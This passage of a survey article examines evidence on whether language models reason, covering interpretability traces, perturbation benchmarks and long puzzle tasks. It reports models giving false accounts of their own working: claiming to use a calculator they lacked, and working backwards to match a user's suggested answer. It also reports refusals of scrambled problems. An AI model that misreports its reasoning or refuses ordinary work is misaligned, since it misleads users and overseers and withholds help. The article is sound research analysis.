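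The results for the larger models are harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the wrong calculation than without it, a difference well within chance for 100 problems. Some responses suggest that the models still used the written steps, although the scores alone could mean they ignored them. In one problem, the altered solution gave 40 − 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo, replaced it with 33 and reached the correct total. Mistral Large also redid the calculation, but didn't mention the error. Both models used the corrected step in the rest of their working.

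The small effect of missing steps doesn't show that large models can do without steps. The shortened solutions ended with "Therefore, the answer is:", but a model could still fill the gap before it answered, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in one example. The figures for unit changes probably overstate the damage, since many of the questions never specified a unit, and answering 14,400 seconds instead of four hours is odd but arithmetically correct.

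Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that larger models resist wrong calculations much better than smaller ones. The scores clearly show this broad pattern, although the researchers had to guess the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. A bigger limitation is that the models were finishing somebody else's solution to an easy problem. A model may try to obey or correct text from a user, and may treat its own working differently. On harder problems, even a large model may be unable to redo a faulty step.

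### Watching a model infer and add

Changing the written steps shows whether they affect the answer, but not what the network does between one token and the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024. They trained a second network, which is easier to interpret, to imitate parts of the first. This network is built from features, patterns of activity that tend to appear with a recognisable idea such as Texas or rhyming. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. They then checked these links in the original model by suppressing or adding features.

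In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" without writing out any steps. In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". The model had made a two-step inference in a single pass. The trace also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so a memorised association was contributing to the answer too.

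The model added 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One estimated the size of the answer and arrived at a number near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the usual school method: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, add the tens. A new trace for this conversation showed the same two routes.

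Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain addition separately from learning to add. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe carrying digits. It learned to add because training rewarded correct numbers, whatever internal method produced them.

The explanation was false, but the model had certainly calculated. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in different kinds of text. One was a table of astronomical observations in which a period of about 39 minutes starts at minute 6 and ends at minute 45. Another was a journal citation where the model had to predict the year, 1995, from the volume number, 36. When the researchers substituted the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Memorising the sentence "36 + 59 = 95" would not have helped the model predict the year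 in a citation.

Other models may add differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers as points on a helix, which is shaped like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by combining rotations, much as one adds hours on a clock face. This account, like the previous one, doesn't involve carrying a 1.

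### An inaccurate explanation is not an absence of reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its addition after it had answered, so that explanation can't have caused the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can cause it. Lindsey and colleagues traced three chains of thought, and each related differently to the model's underlying computation.

In the first case, the model needed the square root of 0.64. It wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the trace confirmed this. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the trace showed no sign of any calculation, so it was apparently guessing. In the third, it needed the same cosine, but the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, divided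 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8.

The researchers then changed the user's suggested answer. In the third case, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new suggestion. In the square-root problem, the model kept finding the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing.

Only the second case looks like an absence of reasoning, but the researchers caution that their method could have missed something. In the third case, the model did a correct division for a bad purpose and presented the result as something else. It then multiplied the written "0.8" by 5, so a step can help cause an answer even when the text misrepresents where the step came from.

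This matters for the dispute about GPT-3, because a critic who catches a model giving a false account of its method still needs other evidence to show that the model did no reasoning. A correct chain of thought also doesn't prove that the model followed it. A user who needs to trust the result is better off checking whether the steps are valid than treating them as a record of how the model reached the result. If every line of the multiplication above is correct, the answer is correct, whatever the network did to produce it.

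### How complete are the accounts from inside?

These traces are the most direct evidence available on the question, but they are very limited. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are selected successes. Even those capture only a small part of what the model was doing. Their method also takes as given which earlier tokens the network attends to, so it can't explain why the model used the user's suggested answer at all. The examples establish that internal inference and false explanations both occur, but not how often.

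Anthropic's team has since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey mostly cites present needs, such as finding out why models have misbehaved, and doesn't quantify how complete an account of a model can be. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

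Some researchers are hopeful about the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. If this is right, researchers could study a network directly instead of first building an imitation of it, but understanding most of the neurons would not be enough to explain how they produce a particular answer.

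Written steps may be revealing less about how models reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In 2022, a model that wrote out no steps had usually done little reasoning, but that inference is much weaker for the models of late 2026.

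## Do models still get the answer right when the same problem is put differently?

A model's written steps may not show how it reached an answer, but testers can also change the problem and see whether the model still gets it right. New names, numbers or formatting should lower a model's accuracy if it relies on having seen the problem before, but not if it works the answer out. Since 2024, researchers have tested this on thousands of questions and have often reported large drops in accuracy. Some of these drops are real failures of reasoning, mostly in older and smaller models. Others occurred because the changes made the problem ambiguous, harder to read or a different problem altogether. The strongest models tested usually lose only a few points on average, but some of their answers still change when they shouldn't.

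### Accuracy drops and flips

The accuracy drop is a model's accuracy on the original questions minus its accuracy on the altered ones. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If *b* of *n* questions go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, then

$$\text{accuracy drop} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

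Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 8 of a ten-question test right and misses 9 and 10. A tester rewords every question, and the model now misses 1 and 2 but gets the rest right. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so the drop is zero, but four of the ten answers changed between right and wrong, which is a flip rate of 40%.

Some flips would happen by chance even without rewording. If a model has probability *p* of getting a question right, two independent attempts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. With *p* = 0.8 on all ten questions, running the identical test twice would produce an average of 3.2 flips, so four flips after rewording would not show a problem. To measure the effect of rewording, the tester has to repeat the original questions too and subtract the number of flips between those repeats.

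A model may be marked wrong because it refused to answer, misread the question, or read it correctly but drew a wrong inference. Only the last is clearly a failure of reasoning, and a score alone doesn't show which one occurred.

### New numbers and small kiwis

The best-known perturbation test is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Apple. The team turned 100 of the GSM8K school math problems into templates, with the names and numbers as variables and conditions, such as divisibility, to ensure that the answers were whole numbers. They filled each template 50 times, producing 50 test sets of 100 questions. They kept the new numbers close to the originals to test reasoning rather than arithmetic. They gave 25 models eight worked examples and had them write out their steps.

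In a second test, the researchers added a clause that sounded relevant but was not supposed to affect the answer. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an added clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
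| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered accuracy more than changing the names, but changing both hardly affected GPT-4o. Gemma 2 9B lost eight points, and its scores on its best and worst test sets were more than 12 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the original questions were in the models' training data. They also argued that a solver who understood the mathematics would not vary so much between versions that need the same steps.

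The variation in scores between question sets is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors fall at random, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions will typically be about 18 points apart. A 12-point gap shows that the model sometimes makes mistakes on problems it can solve, but not that it lacks a method for solving them. The falls in average accuracy are also disputable. Mirzadeh and colleagues found most of them significant using a test that treated the score on the original 100 questions as exact. Their critics Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov treat both scores as samples, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the falls are not significant under those assumptions.

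The added clauses lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause usually didn't help, although a few weaker models improved a lot. The researchers concluded that models probably imitate solution steps from their training data and turn statements into operations without understanding them.

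(They also added conditions that did affect the answer, and most models did worse. But that makes the problem longer, which is a separate matter from robustness.)

### Were the added clauses irrelevant?

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the questions with the added clauses. In March 2026, independent researchers made a new set by having Claude Opus 4.6 write a distracting clause for each of 1,000 questions from the original templates. This produced 945 usable questions. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On the full set, the fall in accuracy closely matched the original result.

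Next, they had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One that passed was a remark that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls. One that failed was a remark that officials later confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change the player's total. On the 117 questions whose clauses passed, accuracy fell by zero to two points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

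The researchers concluded that the models had made a reasonable guess about what the questioner wanted. Someone who mentions undersized kiwis in a counting problem may want them left out. But the filter could have removed difficult cases along with the ambiguous ones. The auditor, GPT-5.5, was itself a language model, so it may have passed mainly the clauses that language models easily dismiss. It passed 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second auditor, passed 36%. The two agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

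Even with these doubts, the original conclusion isn't supported. The falls in accuracy were indistinguishable from zero whichever auditor's selection the researchers used. The set of 117 questions is too small to rule out a fall of a few points, but a fall as large as GPT-4o's original 32 points would have meant about 37 extra errors. Improvements in the models can't explain the difference between the studies, because the researchers used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study came out.

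Without the original data, nobody outside the team can check how many of its clauses were ambiguous. In at least one published example, the model was plainly wrong. The question gives the current prices of Liam's school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks how much he should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90. Nothing in the question suggests paying last year's prices. So the 2024 models did misread some clear questions, but the 32-point fall doesn't measure how often. Adding a truly irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems had little or no measurable effect on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the re-run. The re-run didn't include the small models that had done worst.

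### Alice's brother

On one simple problem, changing the numbers greatly affected how often models answered correctly. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked models how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They used four pairs of numbers, none above seven, and gave each model every version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair and almost never with another. GPT-4o averaged 59% correct across the versions, and most other models were below 40%.

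Control questions helped to locate the error. When the researchers kept the first sentence but asked how many girls there were in total, the answer was still *M* + 1, and models that had failed the original question did well whatever the numbers were. They could therefore read the sentence, work out that Alice is a girl and do the addition. They went wrong in inferring from the sentence how many sisters Alice's brother has.

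The researchers published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the next month, solved nearly every version of it but did badly on an unpublished variant that named both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspected contamination, and they reproduced the pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on the original problem. This shows that contamination can cause the pattern, but not that it did in Claude's case.

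Reasoning models did better on average. On a version about male and female friends, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% and o1-mini 53%, but both models' scores still varied strongly when the numbers in the problem changed. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems, and 0.3% on this one. The scores of o1-preview and o3-mini varied only weakly, though Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out training-data contamination. The study is good evidence that a model can score high on hard benchmarks and still fail an easy problem. But all these models date from early 2025 or before, so it can't show whether the strongest models of 2026 still fail this way.

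### Taking away the right answer

In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) change multiple-choice questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the correct one. For example, a question about the capital of Australia would offer Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". A model can no longer succeed by recognising a familiar pairing of question and answer.

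The study tested 16 models, some proprietary and some open-weight (anyone can download the weights). Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93% when the correct option was "None of the other answers", and several large, widely used models did worse than random guessing. A model guessing at random would pick that option about as often as any other, so a score below chance means that these models systematically preferred a specific wrong answer. Translating the questions between English and Spanish made very little difference, which suggests that the models' success did not depend on exact wording.

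Scores fell more on a public benchmark than on a private set of questions, which Sánchez Salido and colleagues take as a sign of partial contamination. But the altered questions are also harder, because a model has to be confident enough to reject every remaining option instead of just choosing the one that seems best. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show how much of the original score came from memory. Recent models trained for reasoning lost much less than others, though even the least affected model lost 10%. Model size was a poor predictor of which models would do well.

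### Scrambled problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, applied 13 transformations to the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition for secondary-school students, without changing the mathematics. Some transformations reverse the order of the words or the letters within each word. Others mix two problems together word by word, or write the text in lines that run alternately left to right and right to left. The prompt includes the rule for every transformation except harmless double negatives, which need no explanation, so a person with pen and paper could recover the original problem.

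Average accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The five open-weight models did much worse, with average falls of up to 54% and complete failure on some transformations. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, but this was because it refused to answer most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions. Refusals leave the user without an answer, but they are not evidence of bad reasoning.

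Many of the other failures seem to come from trouble reading the altered text. All the models did fairly well when the researchers replaced words with defined substitutes, but the open-weight models did badly when the researchers moved the letters. Models read text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so text broken into single letters is far less familiar to them than to a person. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth in rows and 65% when it ran up and down in columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from recovering the text. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached the limit of 32,000 tokens, and a long decoding uses up some of those tokens.

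To test reasoning without scrambling, they gave the models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open-weight model they tried, from 7 billion to 120 billion weights, was less accurate on the last problem when others came before it. The proprietary models were less affected, though the researchers tested them only on single problems and sequences of four.

The researchers think the model's own earlier working distracts it. In the open-weight models they examined, the middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems and solutions while the model was solving the last problem. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a network can attend to irrelevant text without being misled by it. Whatever the cause, users of these models are better off giving each problem its own conversation.

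### Typing errors and stray characters

Most users make typing errors. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of these and other changes by altering eight existing benchmarks. The changes included typos, split words, extra quotation marks, emotional phrases and paraphrases. The table gives results for the six multiple-choice benchmarks. Each figure is the fall in percentage points under the most damaging change of its kind, averaged over the benchmarks, so a typical change lowers scores less.

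| Model | Errors in words and spacing | Characters around the prompt | Added phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Errors inside words hurt all the models by similar amounts, including the two commercial ones. Stray characters around the prompt hurt the commercial models much less than the open-weight ones. A single kind of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, so a narrow lead on a leaderboard may depend on formatting.

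Romanou and colleagues also worked out how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the form of the question. Let $q_i$ be the share of versions of question *i* that a model gets right, and $\bar q$ its average over all *n* questions. For one benchmark, their brittleness score is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}{\bar q(1-\bar q)}$$

In the ten-question example, the model gets one of two versions right on four questions and both versions right on six. Its score is 0.10 divided by 0.16, or 62.5%. Across the benchmarks, the score was roughly 50% for most open-weight models and above 25% for the commercial ones. A model that makes very few errors can get a high score from a handful of flips, because they can account for most of its variation. The researchers ran each version only once, so the score includes flips that would have happened by chance.

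Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to write out its steps made it more accurate but barely more robust. Its average drop in accuracy under the three most harmful changes to words shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues reported larger effects in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026). They put one typo in each of 10% of the words, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two adjacent characters. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4's average score on four benchmarks fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with wrong keys and to 85.8% with swaps. With reasoning set to high, it fell from 90.5% to 75.8% and 81.8% respectively. Adding "um" or "you know" did almost no harm to the open-weight models, so prompt length was not the problem.

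An error in a familiar word can split it into unusual tokens. In four open-weight models, Zhu and colleagues found that these fragments conveyed the wrong content and drew attention away from the rest of the prompt. Giving a model the original tokens restored its normal accuracy, so its ability to solve the problem was intact.

Some of the errors also changed the problem. A swap can turn 36 pencils into 63, so a model that correctly answers the question as written is marked wrong. On GSM8K problems that the open-weight models had originally solved, swaps led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they affected a number and 33% of the time when they didn't. The 33% still shows a weakness, since people can usually read such text, but results that combine both kinds of swap overstate it.

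The result for GPT-5.4 suggests that reasoning makes typing errors more harmful, but Zhu and colleagues tested this model on only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between the two settings could be largely chance. A fall of nine points or more is less likely to be chance, so a strong 2026 model still seems to have some trouble with misspelt questions.

### Stable averages can hide flips

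Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, left the question itself untouched and put meaningless text in front of it. The text was a long string of invented words, 10,000 tokens in all, which could not plausibly bear on the answer. They asked each question 20 times without this text and 20 times with it, using ten different strings. For question *i*, let $\Delta_i$ be the model's success rate with the text minus its success rate without it. Their measure of instability is the average size of the change, whichever way it goes:

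$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

This measure works like a flip rate for questions that a model gets right only some of the time. The researchers ran the original questions repeatedly to estimate how much of it would arise by chance, and subtracted that amount.

The average accuracy of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in any of these studies, changed by less than one point on each of four benchmarks. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so its instability was higher, at 1.4 to 4.9 points. On the 10% of questions where the text did the most harm, its success rate fell by 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5.4's fell by up to 26 points, and Mistral Large 3's by up to 53.

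The affected questions differed between models. On one benchmark, the average correlation between two models' changes was zero, so a tester could not have picked out the vulnerable questions by reading them. Text far shorter than 10,000 tokens could also change answers. Ten tokens of invented words were enough to change some, and ordinary web pages and earlier, unrelated questions had similar effects. The last case is close to everyday use, where one conversation often covers several subjects.

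Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify the errors behind GPT-5.4's larger changes. In MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, 62% of the new errors on questions where the text did harm were calculation mistakes, 25% were wrong rules, 7% were wrong facts and 6% came from solving the wrong problem. Most of the new errors therefore arose in working out the answer, not in reading the question.

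Those results are for models with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible. Even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 much more stable, but going from medium to high effort didn't reduce the losses on the worst-affected questions for either GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. At high effort, GPT-5.4's calculation mistakes largely disappeared, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

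Reasoning seems to help more here than it did with typing errors, plausibly because the distraction comes before an intact question, and the model can recover by checking its work against that question. If a typing error has changed a number, the correct number may no longer be in the prompt, and further reasoning can't bring it back.

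## How long a chain of reasoning can models carry through?

A model that can solve a reworded school problem may still fail a task of a thousand easy steps, because one mistake can make every later step wrong. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed completely on longer versions of simple puzzles. Seventeen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. These results are compatible, largely because a program caught errors as the proof was being written, while the models in Apple's tests had no such check.

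### How small errors add up

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, with the largest disc at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. To move ten discs, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the nine onto it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* discs need at least $2^n-1$ moves, or 1,023 for ten discs.

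If each step succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, *n* steps all succeed with probability $p^n$. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish the ten-disc puzzle without an error about 36% of the time. At 99% per move, it would do so about once in 29,000 attempts.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula round. The number of steps *H* that a model can complete with probability *s* is

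$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, the number rises to about 693 steps, and at 99.99% to about 6,931. A gain of less than one percentage point can therefore make the longest manageable task ten times as long, even though it looks minor on a test of short questions.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that errors are never corrected, but real tasks can break each of these assumptions. Long tasks are easier than the formula predicts if the model notices a mistake and goes back to fix it, or if a program checks every step. They are harder if one error makes the next more likely.

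### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test how well models carry out a plan, without requiring them to make one or use outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they answered without writing out steps, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main experiment had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. The models also became less accurate on later turns, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

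The researchers then rewrote the earlier turns to find out why. Even when every earlier total was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong totals. Length alone had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion weights, but they too made more mistakes when the earlier turns contained mistakes. One would expect this of a network trained to continue text, since a list full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

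Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and because the software removes the chains of thought from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh.

They also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single response with at least 80% accuracy. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six without writing out the steps. Reasoning models could add far more. The last column below shows the accuracy per step that each result implies, estimated with the formula.

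| Reasoning model | Steps in one response | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

GPT-5 handled 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its implied accuracy per step was less than 0.2 percentage points higher. The 2,176 steps do not strictly form a chain in which each depends on the last, because a model can add the numbers in any order and in groups.

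### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles whose size they could increase while the rules stayed the same. Several of them had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. They used four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi, as described above.
- Checker Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers face each other in a row with one gap between them. They have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over a single checker of the other colour, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves.
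- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs with a boat for two need 11 crossings.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given order and may move only the top block of a stack.

The models had no tools and had to list every move, and a simulator checked each move. The main comparisons were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the same model without reasoning training. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

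On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest, both kinds of model scored zero. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs in Tower of Hanoi (127 or 255 moves), at four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and at three pairs in River Crossing.

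The number of moves alone doesn't explain where models fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but went wrong around the fourth crossing of a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that few of the larger River Crossing puzzles appeared in the models' training data because such puzzles are rare on the web.

A fixed error rate per move doesn't fit the results either. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude made its first wrong move before move 50 with 12 discs, but after move 100 with ten. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the moves that solve ten. If Claude was following that solution, it failed on moves that it could make correctly in the smaller puzzle.

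As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer chains of thought, but close to the point of collapse the chains unexpectedly became shorter, even though most were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues put a solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes, even though following an algorithm should be easier than finding one. They concluded that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

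The algorithm experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The blogger Sean Goedecke objected that the Tower of Hanoi algorithm appears often in training data, so including it in the prompt gave the models no new information. The Checker Jumping algorithm is less familiar, but it consists of trying every possible move and going back after a dead end, which leaves all the searching to the model. Still, the experiment shows that knowing the method for Tower of Hanoi was not enough to carry it out.

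### Were the models failing, or just stopping?

Within days, Alex Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. His three main objections differ a good deal in strength.

His objection to River Crossing was correct. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve it. They dropped those cases from a later version of the paper, but replied that the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

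Lawsen also argued that models shorten their answers to Tower of Hanoi because the full list of moves is so long, citing outputs in which a model said that the pattern continued and that it would stop there. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 discs. Lawsen conceded that most models collapsed well before that, and suggested that they stopped early because they misjudged their own limits. But the simulator found wrong moves, not only unfinished lists. With eight discs, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255, and shortening the answer doesn't explain an illegal move at that point. Random sampling doesn't explain the collapse either, since DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly sooner at temperature zero.

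His third point was that models could solve the puzzle when asked for the answer in another form. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy, but he ran too few trials to give firm figures. The result shows that the models knew the method, but it is little evidence of whether they could have worked it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

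Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the first two objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. No response had to be long, but the model still began to fail at about eight discs. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four discs on. They often moved the same discs back and forth without breaking a rule or getting closer to the solution.

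In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat for four when the researchers used only solvable versions. This takes nearly 200 crossings, but a simple repeated routine is enough, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs. Apple's River Crossing result was therefore due partly to a mistake in the test and partly to a weakness of particular models, while its Tower of Hanoi result held up.

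Gary Marcus welcomed Apple's findings in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an article in Communications of the ACM. He acknowledged that the argument is weaker because many people also make mistakes with eight discs. But he replied that people invented computers to solve long, tedious problems like this one, and that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, had solved the puzzle with a program in 1957.

That is a fair complaint about a product that gives wrong answers, but it undermines the use of the puzzle as a test of unaided reasoning. If the standard is what a person can do with a computer, a model that writes and runs a correct program meets it. Shojaee and colleagues reject that comparison. They point out that a teacher who sets an integral to be done by hand already knows the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. Their tests can therefore still support the claim that, without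 tools, the reasoning models of early 2025 could state a simple procedure and then fail to follow it for a few hundred moves.

### One move at a time

If the trouble lies in carrying out many steps, it should help to have each step done separately and checked. A team mostly at Cognizant, an IT services company, did this with 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. Their system works like this:

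1. It gives the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asks for one move and the position after it.
2. It discards any response that is very long or in the wrong format, because such responses are more often wrong.
3. It repeats the request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It makes that move and starts a new request from the new position.

The system made every move correctly. Voting is powerful here because it multiplies small error rates together. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and there is only one competing answer, a lead of *k* votes picks the right one with probability

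$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so a run of a million moves succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success would be effectively zero. The calculation requires errors to be independent, and they seem to have been. In two runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong both times.

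Errors in Checker Jumping, by contrast, are concentrated in a few steps. In March 2026, Pushkin and Abbé's *LEAD* tested newer models on both of these Apple puzzles, again one move at a time. It gave them a strategy that, unlike Apple's, identifies a good move without searching. In Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare at every step. In Checker Jumping, the models got most steps right almost every time and a few steps wrong more than half the time. Even with voting, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 checkers of each colour and 16% with 12.

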